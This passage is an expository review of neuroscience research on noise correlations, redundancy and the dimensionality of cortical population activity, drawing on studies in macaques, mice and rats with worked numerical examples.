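Cohen and Maunsell (2009), in *Attention improves performance primarily by reducing interneuronal correlations*, used electrode arrays to record from area V4 in both hemispheres of two macaques. Two striped patches flashed on and off, and the monkey had to notice when either one changed orientation. In each block of trials, a cue indicated where 80 per cent of the changes would happen, and the monkeys detected changes much better there.

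Attention raised the firing rates of single cells by roughly a tenth and made them slightly less variable. Its largest effect was to reduce noise correlations between cells in the same hemisphere by about half. Correlations were low in one hemisphere and high in the other on the same trials, so a general change in alertness could not explain the result.

To find out which effect of attention mattered most, Cohen and Maunsell measured how well groups of about 40 units distinguished the original orientation from the changed one (d'). They then simulated groups in which attention altered only one property. The drop in correlations alone reproduced 81 per cent of the improvement in d', the higher firing rates 10 per cent, and the lower variability of individual cells almost none.

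The formula for uniform correlation gives similar proportions. For 40 neurons, halving a noise correlation of 0.1 raises the equivalent number of independent neurons from 8.2 to 13.6, which improves d' by 29 per cent. If every cell fires 10 per cent more and its variance grows in proportion to its firing rate, d' improves by only about 5 per cent.

How correlations affect performance depends on the task. In these recordings, 92 per cent of the units responded more strongly to the changed patch, so the best decoder was close to a plain average, which cannot remove shared noise. Cohen and Maunsell note that higher correlations could improve performance when the best decoder subtracts one group of cells from another.

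Some of the shared noise seems to come from the animal's state. In *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations*, Rabinowitz, Goris and colleagues (2015) fitted a model to V4 recordings and found a few signals that scale the responses of many cells up and down together. When the monkey directed its attention, the corresponding signal fluctuated less. Attention can also add shared noise because it varies from trial to trial, even when the stimulus and instructions stay the same. Denfield, Ecker and colleagues (2018) studied this source of correlation in V1 in *Attentional fluctuations induce shared variability in macaque primary visual cortex*.

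Training, like attention, often lowers noise correlations. The V4 study *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding* describes this drop as a consistent result of learning across visual areas, although experiments differ on how much it helps a decoder. In their letter published with *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability*, the editors call the link between better performance and lower correlations "a highly robust result".

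These findings come from comparing correlations with performance, without controlling the correlations directly. In *Optogenetically induced low-frequency correlations impair perception*, Nandy, Nassi and colleagues (2019) controlled them using optogenetics, in which neurons carry a light-sensitive protein so that light can change their activity. They imposed slow fluctuations on V4 neurons during a task that demanded attention. Correlations between pairs of neurons rose, and the animals became worse at fine discriminations. This is good evidence that shared noise can harm perception, but it doesn't measure how much harm the cortex's own correlations do, because the experimenters supplied the noise.

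### Redundancy that grows with learning

Lower average correlations do not necessarily mean lower redundancy, because only noise that resembles a change in the stimulus limits information. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) measured redundancy itself, as the Fisher information in shuffled responses minus that in the actual responses, and found that it rose with training (*Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*).

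Two macaques each learned two tasks over several weeks. In the "cardinal" task they distinguished orientations of 0 and 90 degrees, and in the "oblique" task 45 and 135 degrees. On each trial the monkey saw flickering visual noise for 1.6 seconds, with a variable amount of one orientation mixed in, then looked at one of two targets to report its choice. An array of 96 electrodes recorded from V4 throughout. To compare sessions fairly, Liu and colleagues kept the number of units they analysed constant within each course of training, at 17 and 18 units in one monkey and 44 and 55 in the other.

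Redundancy was close to zero at the start of all four courses of training and had risen significantly by the end of each. It was higher in sessions when the monkey used the stimulus better (rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.74). Late in training, about half of the information in an average unit was redundant.

The information carried by the recorded groups also increased with learning in three of the four courses. It showed no significant trend in the fourth, where the monkey seemed to be looking for one orientation rather than comparing two. Redundancy and information can grow together. In an invented example, 20 neurons each carry 0.01 units of information before training and share none of it, so the group carries 0.20. After training, each neuron carries 0.03, and the separate amounts add up to 0.60. If half of that is redundant, the group carries 0.30.

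Redundancy might have grown simply because the group had more information to share. Liu and colleagues therefore checked what fraction of each neuron's information was redundant, and found that it also grew, from about zero to 50 per cent.

Average noise correlations fell in one course of training, rose in another and stayed the same in two, so measuring only the average would have missed the change. This removes much of the conflict with earlier training experiments, most of which reported average correlations. Some conflict remains with Cohen and Maunsell, who found that lower correlations improved the population's d'. The two tasks may explain the difference, because a fluctuation common to all the cells does more harm when nearly all of them respond more strongly to the stimulus change than when they prefer different orientations. Attention could suppress common fluctuations while training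 adds task-specific ones.

### Shared beliefs and feedback

Liu and colleagues explain the rise in redundancy with a theory called generative inference, in which a sensory neuron's activity represents the brain's current estimate of some feature of the world. This estimate combines evidence from the eyes with what the brain already expects. In the experiment, the orientation in one part of the image predicts the orientation everywhere else, and the early frames predict the later ones. Once the animal has learned this, later brain areas can combine evidence from many V4 cells into an estimate of the orientation and feed it back to V4. Each cell's activity then reflects evidence from other cells.

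The feedback also spreads errors. If the combined estimate leans towards 90 degrees on a trial when the image shows 0, the feedback pushes the whole population towards the pattern for 90 degrees. This shared error has the form of information-limiting correlations, which would be a by-product of the feedback giving each cell more information.

Simulations of such a network produced the same pattern as the recordings. In small groups of model neurons, redundancy grew because the individual neurons gained information. The total information in all 256 model neurons fell, however, since feedback can spread information about the stimulus but cannot create it. The recordings covered only a few dozen units, and V4 has vastly more neurons, so the rise in measured information is compatible with the loss across V4 as a whole that the theory predicts. A later brain area that receives input from only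 some V4 cells would still benefit, and in the simulation it benefited most when it received input from the fewest.

Two further results support a temporary signal, such as feedback, over permanent rewiring of the pathway from the eye. At the end of most sessions, the monkeys watched similar stimuli without judging them. Late in training, in three of the four courses, the same neurons were significantly less redundant during this viewing than during the task. Redundancy also grew within single trials, across eight successive 200-millisecond periods in three courses and within the first 450 milliseconds in the fourth.

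However, feedback from later areas is only one possible source. Liu and colleagues accept that sideways connections between similarly tuned V4 cells could also spread the information. Wandering attention is another possibility. If a trained monkey attends more to one orientation on some trials and to the other on the rest, V4 activity would shift along the axis that separates the two orientations, and this effect would largely disappear during passive viewing. Better attention could also raise the information in single cells. Signals related to the coming choice might also contribute. In the auditory cortex of mice, *Experience-driven development of decision-related representations in the auditory cortex* reports higher noise correlations around the moment when a mouse licks to give its answer than just before it. Liu and colleagues controlled for eye movements, but not for every signal that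 accompanies a decision. Blocking the feedback to V4 while recording there would test the feedback explanation more directly.

The sample is also small. The four courses of training involved only two animals, so they are not four independent replications, and the details differed between them. Each monkey had learned to perform one of its tasks consistently before surgeons implanted the electrodes, so two of the four records do not begin with an untrained animal. The rise in redundancy is well supported for these monkeys, but the explanation for it is less certain.

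The theory could explain the old puzzle of why a single MT neuron can perform about as well as the monkey it was recorded from. After training, each cell would carry evidence from many others, so pooling cells would add little. One difficulty is that learning doesn't change the tuning of neurons in MT and neighbouring MST, according to the contrast-learning report. If training gives single MT cells more information, it must do so mainly by making them less variable.

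### How limiting correlations can help behaviour

An animal can act only on the information that later neurons receive and use. Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, argue that the cortex may trade some information for more reliable transmission. Their main evidence comes from recordings of the mouse posterior parietal cortex, a region that links sensation to action. Mice ran through a virtual maze and chose which way to turn based on the location of a sound or the visual cues they had passed.

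In 2021, Panzeri and collaborators reported that noise correlations in this region reduced the information about the stimulus. Contrary to the usual reasoning, the correlations were stronger when the mice chose correctly than when they made mistakes. The researchers then modelled the choice on each trial. A mouse was more likely to choose the answer decoded from its neurons when different neurons, or the same neurons at different moments, pointed to the same answer, and correlations made such agreement more common.

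One possible mechanism is that many neurons add up inputs over only 5 to 10 milliseconds, so spikes that arrive together have more effect than spikes that arrive apart. A hypothetical cell fires only when its two inputs both fire in the same 10-millisecond window. Each input fires in 20 per cent of windows for stimulus A and 10 per cent for stimulus B. The table compares independent inputs with inputs whose noise correlation from window to window is 0.3, over 100 windows.

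| | Independent inputs | Correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Output spikes for A | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Output spikes for B | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| d' from the two inputs' total count | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| d' from the output cell's count | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Correlation reduces the information the inputs carry but increases the information that reaches the next cell. Either way, the output still carries much less information than the input, because a cell that does not respond to single spikes discards most of it. In a fuller mathematical model that Koren and Panzeri describe, information transmission is greatest at moderate correlations, roughly comparable to those in the cortex. They also cite evidence that correlations are weaker in sensory areas, where precise encoding matters more, and stronger in areas closer to the decision.

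Monkeys have shown a similar pattern. Koren, Lochmann and colleagues (2016) trained monkeys to report whether two successive images had the same orientation, and found that correlations in visual cortex were higher on correct trials (*Noise correlations in V4 area correlate with behavioral performance*).

The light-driven fluctuations in V4, which worsened monkeys' performance, seem to contradict this. But Nandy and colleagues added slow fluctuations, which only slightly increase the number of spikes that coincide within a few milliseconds, and the proposed benefit comes from those coincidences. The evidence for the benefit is also weaker in one respect, because the parietal experiments measured correlations without manipulating them. When a mouse is more engaged, its neural activity might be more strongly correlated and its choices better without one causing the other. The recordings do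 show that stronger limiting correlations need not accompany worse behaviour.

### Stimulating a few cells

Experimenters can also activate chosen cells and test whether the animal notices. Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, then stimulated single neurons there. Stimulating one neuron had a small but real effect, raising the response rate by about 5 percentage points above the rate without stimulation.

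Dalgleish and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, activated different numbers of neurons in mice using two-photon optogenetics, which aims light at individual cells. The mice could detect the activation of about 14 neurons, each firing about 10 spikes. In an earlier experiment with diffuse light, the estimated threshold was about 60 neurons and 300 spikes. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that the diffuse light also reached many cells too weakly to make them fire, and that activating cells close together may recruit other neurons more effectively.

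The threshold of 14 is surprisingly low given the noise in the cortex. Suppose 100,000 cells produce a total of 10,000 spikes during the stimulation. If the cells fired independently, the total would vary with a standard deviation of about 100 spikes, and an extra 140 spikes from the stimulated cells would be noticeable. With a noise correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 3,200 spikes, and the extra 140 would be far too few to detect. So the mice almost certainly did not rely on the total spike count alone. Either later areas had learned to give these cells more weight, or the local circuit amplified their activity.

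Marshel and colleagues (2019) found evidence that the mouse's visual cortex amplifies activity. They activated small groups of neurons with the same preferred orientation, and the mice responded as they had learned to respond to a real grating of that orientation. The activity spread from the stimulated cells to many others with similar tuning. Stimulating a few cells could therefore trigger the judgement, but many more may have supported it.

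*Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, which models how a circuit could detect stimulation without becoming unstable, reviews an experiment on monkeys' visual cortex. Over a few thousand trials of practice, the smallest current the monkeys could detect fell from about 50 to about 5 microamperes. The number of neurons that must be stimulated for detection therefore depends partly on how long the animal has practised. Direct stimulation can also bypass the cortical layer where sensory signals normally arrive, so the animal may have to learn to use an unfamiliar pattern of activity.

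Mice can also detect stimulation in brain regions that do not handle sensory signals. *Optoception* describes mice that learned to use stimulation in several brain regions as a cue. Some could detect a single pulse of light in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, but this does not show that one pulse performs the region's normal function. The effect of a given burst of activity also varies, as the title of *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* indicates.

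Detection is a very small part of what a sensory area does. A mouse that reports whether something happened gives at most one bit per trial, while its visual cortex normally represents where objects are, how they move and what they look like. The stimulation experiments are strong evidence that a few cells can influence behaviour, though they don't show that a cortex with 14 neurons could perceive anything. They also make it less likely that each neuron's contribution is negligible in a huge average.

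### Many activity patterns for one movement

Redundancy has another meaning in the control of movement, where very different patterns of activity can produce the same result. Millions of neurons in the motor cortex and related areas influence about thirty muscles in the arm and hand, so many patterns must be equivalent. If the brain could choose freely among them, it could use that freedom for something else, such as planning the next movement.

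Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, used a brain-computer interface, a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands, to test how free that choice is. Three macaques moved a cursor with the activity of 85 to 94 units in the motor cortex. The experimenters wrote the rule that converted activity into cursor velocity, so they knew exactly which patterns would produce the same velocity. In a simplified case where velocity depends only on the sum of two neurons' rates, rates of 10 and 2 spikes per second would move the cursor exactly as 6 and 6 would.

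Hennig and colleagues found the ten dimensions in which the units varied together most strongly. Two of these controlled the cursor, and the other eight had no effect on it. In each session, the monkeys used two conversion rules in turn. The experimenters used data recorded under one rule to predict activity in the eight dimensions that had no effect under the other, and compared six hypotheses about how the brain chooses among patterns that move the cursor in the same way.

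| Hypothesis about the activity that does not move the cursor | Average mismatch with the data |
|---|---|
| The brain uses as few spikes as possible | 73% |
| All physiologically possible patterns are equally likely | 57% |
| Activity stays as close as possible to one baseline pattern | 31% |
| Patterns occur as often as under the other rule, whatever the cursor is doing | 24% |
| The monkey reuses the pattern for the same direction and corrects only the part that moves the cursor | 17% |
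| Each cursor-related pattern keeps its usual accompanying activity | 13% |

The last hypothesis had the smallest mismatch in 41 of 42 sessions and came close to the best score possible with the amount of data. Activity that had no effect on the cursor was still tied to the activity that moved it. When the task required a certain pattern in the two dimensions that moved the cursor, activity in the other eight varied only as it usually did alongside that pattern.

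It would therefore be a mistake to count the eight dimensions as 80 per cent spare capacity. A brain that tried to plan one movement while making another might not be able to set the two patterns independently. But the experiment did not test the most the monkeys could do, because they earned rewards only for moving the cursor and had no reason to vary the other dimensions. Weeks of training on a second task that used those dimensions might weaken the link between the two patterns.

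### Silencing and cell loss

Experiments that remove neurons are difficult to interpret, even though they seem the most direct way to find out how many an animal needs. *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* estimated that pooling 50 to 100 individually unreliable V1 neurons could account for a mouse's performance. It also includes a silencing experiment, in which four mice judged the orientation of faint gratings shown for 100 milliseconds. On a random half of the trials, blue light activated inhibitory cells in V1 on both sides of the brain, which suppressed the neurons around them. The mice performed significantly worse on those trials. The same light did not significantly affect two control mice that lacked the protein that makes the inhibitory cells sensitive to light.

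So a task that might need only a hundred neurons' worth of information still depends on the area that contains them. Both can be true because the light suppressed informative and uninformative cells alike. Measuring how many cells are spare would require silencing increasing, randomly chosen fractions of V1 and seeing when performance begins to fall.

Even that experiment could overstate how many neurons the task needs. Sudden silencing gives later areas no time to readjust, so they would still be using weights suited to the full input, as in the earlier example of a silenced cell in a pair. Silencing one area also removes input that other areas may need for reasons unrelated to the task.

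Permanent damage raises a different problem, because what appears to survive depends on the test. After damage to V1, people lose conscious sight in the affected part of the visual field, but some can still point to things they say they cannot see, or guess correctly about them (blindsight). Experimenters who counted correct guesses would conclude that some vision remains without V1, but if they relied on what people reported seeing, they would conclude that the damage had abolished it.

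The effects of gradual cell loss can stay hidden for a long time. In Parkinson's disease, movement problems usually become noticeable only after a substantial share of the dopamine-producing neurons has died. Until then, the surviving neurons may release more dopamine, the cells that receive it may become more sensitive, and other circuits may take over part of the work. These changes can keep behaviour looking normal while using up the system's reserves, so the late onset of symptoms does not show that the lost neurons were spare.

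Some compensation needs no learning. Koren and Panzeri describe model networks in which a neuron fires only when its spike would reduce the error in the signal that the population represents. These networks tolerate the loss of neurons because, when a cell dies, the error it used to correct grows and makes other cells fire. If ten equal cells share a signal and one dies, the other nine can restore it by firing about 11 per cent more. If five die, the survivors must double their rates. The compensation fails once the survivors reach their highest possible rates, or when no remaining neuron can push the signal in a needed direction. Until then, measuring only the signal would reveal no damage, although each surviving neuron would be using more energy.

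Shared information protects a population in another way. Two populations of 100 neurons could both estimate an angle with an error of 1 degree. In one, the neurons are independent. In the other, half of each neuron's information is redundant, as in the trained monkeys' V4, and each neuron alone carries twice as much information as a neuron in the first population. The errors below hold if the decoder readjusts and the limiting noise stays the same.

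| Neurons lost | Error with independent neurons | Error with half the information redundant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00° | 1.00° |
| 50 | 1.41° | 1.22° |
| 90 | 3.16° | 2.35° |

The redundant population loses precision more slowly as neurons become unavailable, whether because they have died or because they don't connect to the cell that uses the information. This supports the idea that some redundancy is useful, but it doesn't show that the cortex evolved redundancy for that purpose.

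Relearning makes the count of spare neurons even less certain. Suppose an animal loses a third of the neurons in some area, fails a task for a week and then returns to its old score after practice. The recovery shows that the remaining two thirds can support the task after retraining, but not that they were supporting it alone before the damage, or that the animal kept its other abilities. Practice may have recruited cells that once served a different function, and only a test of that function would then reveal the loss.

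To measure convincingly how many neurons an animal needs, researchers would therefore have to test the same animals soon after the loss and again after retraining, on many tasks and in both easy and noisy conditions. The immediate score would tend to overstate that number, and the later score on a practised task would tend to understate it.

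## How many dimensions does cortical activity have?

A population can be heavily redundant for one variable and still vary in hundreds of independent ways, because a brain area usually handles many variables at once. Neuroscientists estimate the number of independent ways, or dimensions, by recording many neurons and analyzing how their activity varies together. Published estimates for the cortex range from one dimension to about a thousand, and in the largest recording the number was still rising as the count of neurons included reached a million. Much of this range comes from differences in what the animals were doing, how long the recordings lasted and which measure of dimensionality the experimenters chose.

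### Counting directions with the participation ratio

At any moment, the activity of N neurons is a point in a space with N axes, one for each neuron's firing rate. Over a recording these points form a cloud, and the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are its perpendicular axes. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance along one of them. The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into a count:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

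If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. Unequal eigenvalues lower it, so eigenvalues of 100 and 1 give a ratio of only 1.02. Clouds of different shapes can have the same ratio. Eigenvalues of 6, 2 and 1 describe a three-dimensional cloud, and 5, 4 and 0 describe a flat one, but both give 1.98.

For N neurons with equal variance σ² and the same correlation c in every pair, there is no need to find the eigenvalues one by one. Their sum equals the sum of the neurons' variances, Nσ². The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix. The N diagonal entries contribute σ⁴ each, and the N(N − 1) others contribute c²σ⁴ each. So

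PR = N / [1 + (N − 1)c²]

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for averaging, but with c² in place of c. Its ceiling is therefore 1/c² instead of 1/c, which for c = 0.1 means 100 instead of 10.

| Neurons | Participation ratio | Independent neurons the population is worth for averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 |

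The gap arises because the shared fluctuation occupies a single direction. In a large population, that direction holds a tenth of the variance, and the rest is spread evenly across all the others. An average captures the shared direction in full, but that direction is only one of many that contribute to the participation ratio. Another common measure, the number of directions needed to cover 90 per cent of the variance, would be about 8,900 for the 10,000 neurons in the table.

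If correlations differ between pairs, c² in the formula becomes the average squared correlation, so negative correlations lower the participation ratio as much as positive ones of the same size. Suppose two equal pools of neurons have correlations of 0.1 within each pool and −0.1 between them. The ceiling on the participation ratio is still 100, but the precision of a plain average over all the neurons has no ceiling, because the pools' shared noise cancels. The jittered population from the theory section has pairwise correlations of only about 0.01, so the participation ratio of its noise can reach about 10,000, yet the population is never worth more than 100 independent neurons for judging direction.

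The covariance matrix can describe noise at a fixed stimulus, average responses to different stimuli, or all the neurons' activity during a recording. These choices can give very different numbers of dimensions for the same neurons.

### Few dimensions in simple tasks

The first counts were low. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects, several of them in motor or prefrontal cortex. Between 1 and 12 dimensions captured a large share of the variance in recordings of 20 to nearly 1,000 units. These few dimensions were often informative. In macaque prefrontal cortex, for example, the curved path of the activity showed how a circuit could weigh sensory evidence differently depending on context.

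If a dozen dimensions describe the activity of hundreds of motor neurons, the rest might seem to be copies. Gao and colleagues showed why this doesn't follow. They considered activity averaged over many repeats of the same movement. A reach lasts about 600 milliseconds (T), and the population needs a certain time (τ) before its pattern changes appreciably, so during one reach the activity can turn in a new direction only about T/τ times. The same argument applies to the angle of the reach. If the pattern changes appreciably only when the angle changes by Δ radians, a full circle of reaches offers about 2π/Δ different patterns. With the constants from their proof, the participation ratio D satisfies

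D ≤ 4T / (τΔ)

They call the right-hand side the neural task complexity. Dimensionality can exceed neither this value nor the number of recorded neurons.

Gao and colleagues then applied the bound to recordings from two monkeys reaching in eight directions. For one monkey, with 109 recorded units, τ was 126 milliseconds and Δ was 1.82 radians, which gives a bound of 10.5, and the measured dimensionality was 7.1. For the other, with 42 units, the bound was 8.6 and the measured dimensionality was 4.6. When they analysed slices of the data at a fixed angle or a fixed time, discarding half or two thirds of the units hardly changed the dimensionality. If the unrecorded cells behave like the recorded ones, recording all roughly 500 million neurons in the motor cortex would not raise the dimensionality above these bounds in this task.

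Gao and colleagues conclude that the activity was as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of the responses allowed. This is a slight overstatement, since the measured values were 68 and 53 per cent of the bounds. Their main point still holds, because a count that could not have exceeded 10.5 is little evidence of how many dimensions motor cortex could use in a richer task. Averaging over trials also discards everything that differs from one reach to the next.

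Even a network with no special organization could produce the shortfall below the bound. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, modelled 800 randomly connected neurons and calculated the participation ratio that an experimenter would measure in a recording of limited length. Cortical activity often takes about 100 milliseconds to change and a reach lasts about a second, so a recording of one reach contains roughly ten independent patterns, which span at most about ten dimensions however the neurons are connected. For windows longer than the time the activity takes to change, the random network's dimensionality could be as low as that in Gao and colleagues' monkeys. Zhao and colleagues attribute the mismatch at shorter windows to details of single neurons that their model leaves out.

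Over the duration of a reach, the possible values spanned only about three dimensions, and even independent neurons would give a similar result. The match is therefore weak evidence that motor cortex is random, but it shows that low dimensionality is equally weak evidence of special wiring. In the model, the number of dimensions explored over a very long time is a fixed fraction of the number of neurons. Measuring this number in 800 neurons would require the same behaviour to continue for much longer than 80 seconds (800 times 100 milliseconds). Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the orientation of the activity cloud between two behaviours instead, because orientation depends more on the wiring than the number of dimensions does.

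### Thousands of images and a power law

A richer set of stimuli raises the bound. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed awake mice about 2,800 natural images, each at least twice, while imaging about 10,000 V1 neurons at a time. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalyses these recordings and reports about 30 linear dimensions when the mice saw only 32 images or gratings, and about 1,000 when they saw the large set. Gao and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of dependence, because the bound for a finite set of stimuli is the number of stimuli.

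The thousand dimensions could have been mostly noise, so the experimenters used the repeats to exclude the noise. Their method, cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA), finds the main directions from the responses to one presentation of the images. It then measures the covariance of activity along each direction between the two presentations. Suppose the images cause a variance of 1 along some direction and noise adds 3. The variance across images is 4 in either presentation, but the covariance between presentations is 1, because the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other.

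The variance along the nth direction was roughly proportional to 1/n. This spectrum has no natural cut-off between important directions and the rest, so different measures of dimensionality give very different counts. For 10,000 directions, the participation ratio is 58. About half the variance lies in the first 75 directions, and the rest is spread across the other 9,900 or so.

Stringer and colleagues explained the 1/n law as a compromise between efficiency and smoothness. A population that spread its variance evenly over all dimensions would use its range efficiently, but the fine details of an image would affect the response as much as its main features, so two almost identical images could produce completely different responses. They proved that, for stimuli that vary in d dimensions, the code can be smooth only if the variance of the nth dimension falls faster than n to the power −(1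 + 2/d). For natural images, d is large and this exponent is close to −1. V1 therefore seemed to have as many dimensions as a smooth code allows. Natural images have a power-law spectrum of their own, but the 1/n law persisted when the experimenters removed that spectrum from the images.

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that cvPCA is biased. Noise tilts the directions it finds, so the first direction no longer captures the most signal variance. In simulations matched to the recordings, the fitted exponent was too low. Their own method uses unbiased estimators of the average eigenvalue, the average squared eigenvalue and averages of higher powers, which don't require estimating directions. It then fits the spectrum that best reproduces these averages.

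For the original seven recordings, this method gave a power law with an exponent of about 0.5 up to about the tenth direction, and another with an exponent of 1.2 after it. The participation ratio was 1.68 times as high as the 1/n law predicts, but 357 directions captured 75 per cent of the variance, compared with 902 under the 1/n law. The participation ratio is higher because the first ten directions share their variance more evenly, and fewer directions are needed to reach 75 per cent because the variance falls faster after them.

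An exponent of 1.2 is still compatible with a smooth code, but it means V1 isn't at the limit, so the compromise no longer explains the exact shape of the spectrum. Pospisil and Pillow add that an even spectrum is efficient only when noise is low. When the input is noisy, a good code averages over the noise, and the variance falls off more steeply.

Their analysis also shows that the redundancy among these cells is useful. Because many neurons contribute to each of the first ten directions, the signal-to-noise ratio along those directions was on average 7.7 times that of a typical single neuron. Later brain areas could therefore read activity along those directions far more reliably than the activity of any one cell.

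Similar spectra appear in primates. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 for 166 neurons in macaque V1, but notes that the sample is small. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024), brain scans of people viewing thousands of images fit a power law over almost four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) reports that a power law fits well in most areas of the same processing stream but poorly in several higher areas. Each point in such a scan averages over many neurons, so the number of dimensions at the level of single cells cannot be determined from scans. The macaque analysis and the 2025 scan analysis also used cvPCA, so their exponents may be too low for the reason Pospisil and Pillow give.

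### A million neurons

Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged a million neurons across the mouse cortex almost simultaneously. Half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to the animals' behaviour. The number of further dimensions grew with the number of neurons, with no sign of a limit. These further dimensions had no immediate connection with behaviour, and their activity patterns were fine-grained and extended across the cortex.

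Manley and colleagues had no repeated images to identify noise with, so they used shared variance component analysis. *Dynamic neuronal ensembles encode burst-suppression revealed by cortex-wide optical-electrical interfaces* describes how the method divides the neurons into two sets in a checkerboard pattern, so that light leaking between neighbouring cells has little effect. The method finds pairs of directions, one in each set, whose activity rises and falls together in one part of the recording, then measures how strongly they covary in another part. In that study, a dimension counted only if its shared variance was more than four standard deviations above the average for data with the timing scrambled.

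This excludes noise private to single neurons but keeps every fluctuation the two sets share, so much of what earlier sections called noise correlation counts as reliable activity. Stringer and colleagues' cvPCA would discard the same fluctuations unless they recurred when the image appeared again. A dimension therefore means something different in the million-neuron recording than in the response to images.

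Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* presents the result as evidence that small recordings had misled neuroscientists about the brain's complexity. Other researchers doubt that dimensionality grows without limit. *A detailed investigation of Shared Variance Component Analysis* finds that it remains bounded as neurons are added. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolates from electrode recordings and finds that the participation ratio grows ever more slowly relative to the number of neurons.

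Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Suppose the shared variance along the nth direction falls as n to the power −1.2. The participation ratio then never exceeds 23, however many neurons an experimenter records. The number of detectable dimensions still grows, because each added neuron helps average out private noise and brings weaker shared signals above the detection threshold. If the variance falls as 1/n instead, going from 10,000 dimensions to a million raises the participation ratio from 58 to only 126. A hundredfold increase in neurons can therefore reveal many new dimensions without greatly changing the largest ones' share of the variance.

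Small recordings cannot show whether dimensionality has a ceiling. Ten neurons with correlations of 0.1 have a participation ratio of 9.2, so in a group that small, dimensionality seems to grow linearly with the number of neurons even though its ceiling is 100. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found such linear growth in the taste cortex of rats. Dimensionality grew more with each added neuron between trials than while the rats were tasting something, so a stimulus can reduce the number of dimensions.

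Manley and colleagues call the additional dimensions internal variables and suggest that some may be cognitive. The recording is strong evidence that large populations of neurons share many weak patterns of activity, but much weaker evidence about what those patterns do. The patterns might reflect thoughts or plans, small movements that the cameras missed, or fluctuations that the rest of the brain does not use.

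### Too few samples, too few dimensions

The number of samples limits the count in much the same way as the number of neurons. Activity recorded at n moments cannot span more than n − 1 dimensions. Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, derives the effect on the participation ratio. If its true value is d, then n independent samples with Gaussian variation give, to a good approximation,

PR(n) = d(n − 1) / (d + n)

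| True participation ratio | Measured with 100 samples | With 1,000 samples | With 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 908 | 5,000 |

With 100 samples, a population with 1,000 dimensions looks almost identical to one with 10,000. Successive moments in a recording also resemble each other, so 10,000 frames may contain far fewer than 10,000 independent samples.

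Researchers often plot the participation ratio against the amount of data on logarithmic axes and report the slope as a scaling exponent of the neural code. Amin's formula gives a slope of about d/(d + n) for independent samples, which is close to 1 when samples are scarce, 0.5 when n equals d, and close to 0 when samples are plentiful. The same population can therefore produce any exponent between 0 and 1, depending on the amount of data.

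Amin demonstrated the problem on one recording of 11,311 neurons in mouse V1. He got exponents of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 depending on what he added at each step. He repeated the analysis with random subsets of the same sizes to find out how much of each exponent came from sampling alone.

| What each step adds | Exponent | Exponent for random subsets of the same sizes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
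| Random stimuli | 0.253 | 0.233 | 0.020 |
| Directions of motion, in order | 0.305 | 0.065 | 0.240 |
| Neighbouring neurons | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.004 |

Only the directions of motion gave an exponent far above that of the random subsets used as controls. The control exponents differ because the analysis of random stimuli began with 50 presentations, where dimensionality is still rising quickly, while the analysis of directions began with 547. Across 18 recordings, exponents for random stimuli ranged from 0.11 to 0.75 and almost exactly matched those of their controls.

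Manley and colleagues also added neighbouring neurons at each step, but Amin's result does not refute theirs. Amin found that neighbours add dimensions at nearly the same rate as randomly chosen cells, which is compatible with real growth in both cases. Manley and colleagues also used a different estimator. But Amin's result does mean that exponents from two laboratories, or from a brain and an artificial network, can be compared only if the amount of data is matched.

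### Does dimensionality mislead?

In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (2026), Perich argues that the debate over high and low dimensionality may be a distraction. He distinguishes the number of recorded neurons, the embedding dimensionality (the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity), and the intrinsic dimensionality (the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within it). For example, a sheet of paper folded into a crane occupies three dimensions, but two coordinates can locate any word printed on it.

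His example from the brain is the rat's grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced places. In recordings of more than a hundred of these cells, the activity mostly occupied about six linear dimensions. Within those six, it lay on a doughnut-shaped surface, where two coordinates specify any point, and those two coordinates were enough to decode the animal's position accurately.

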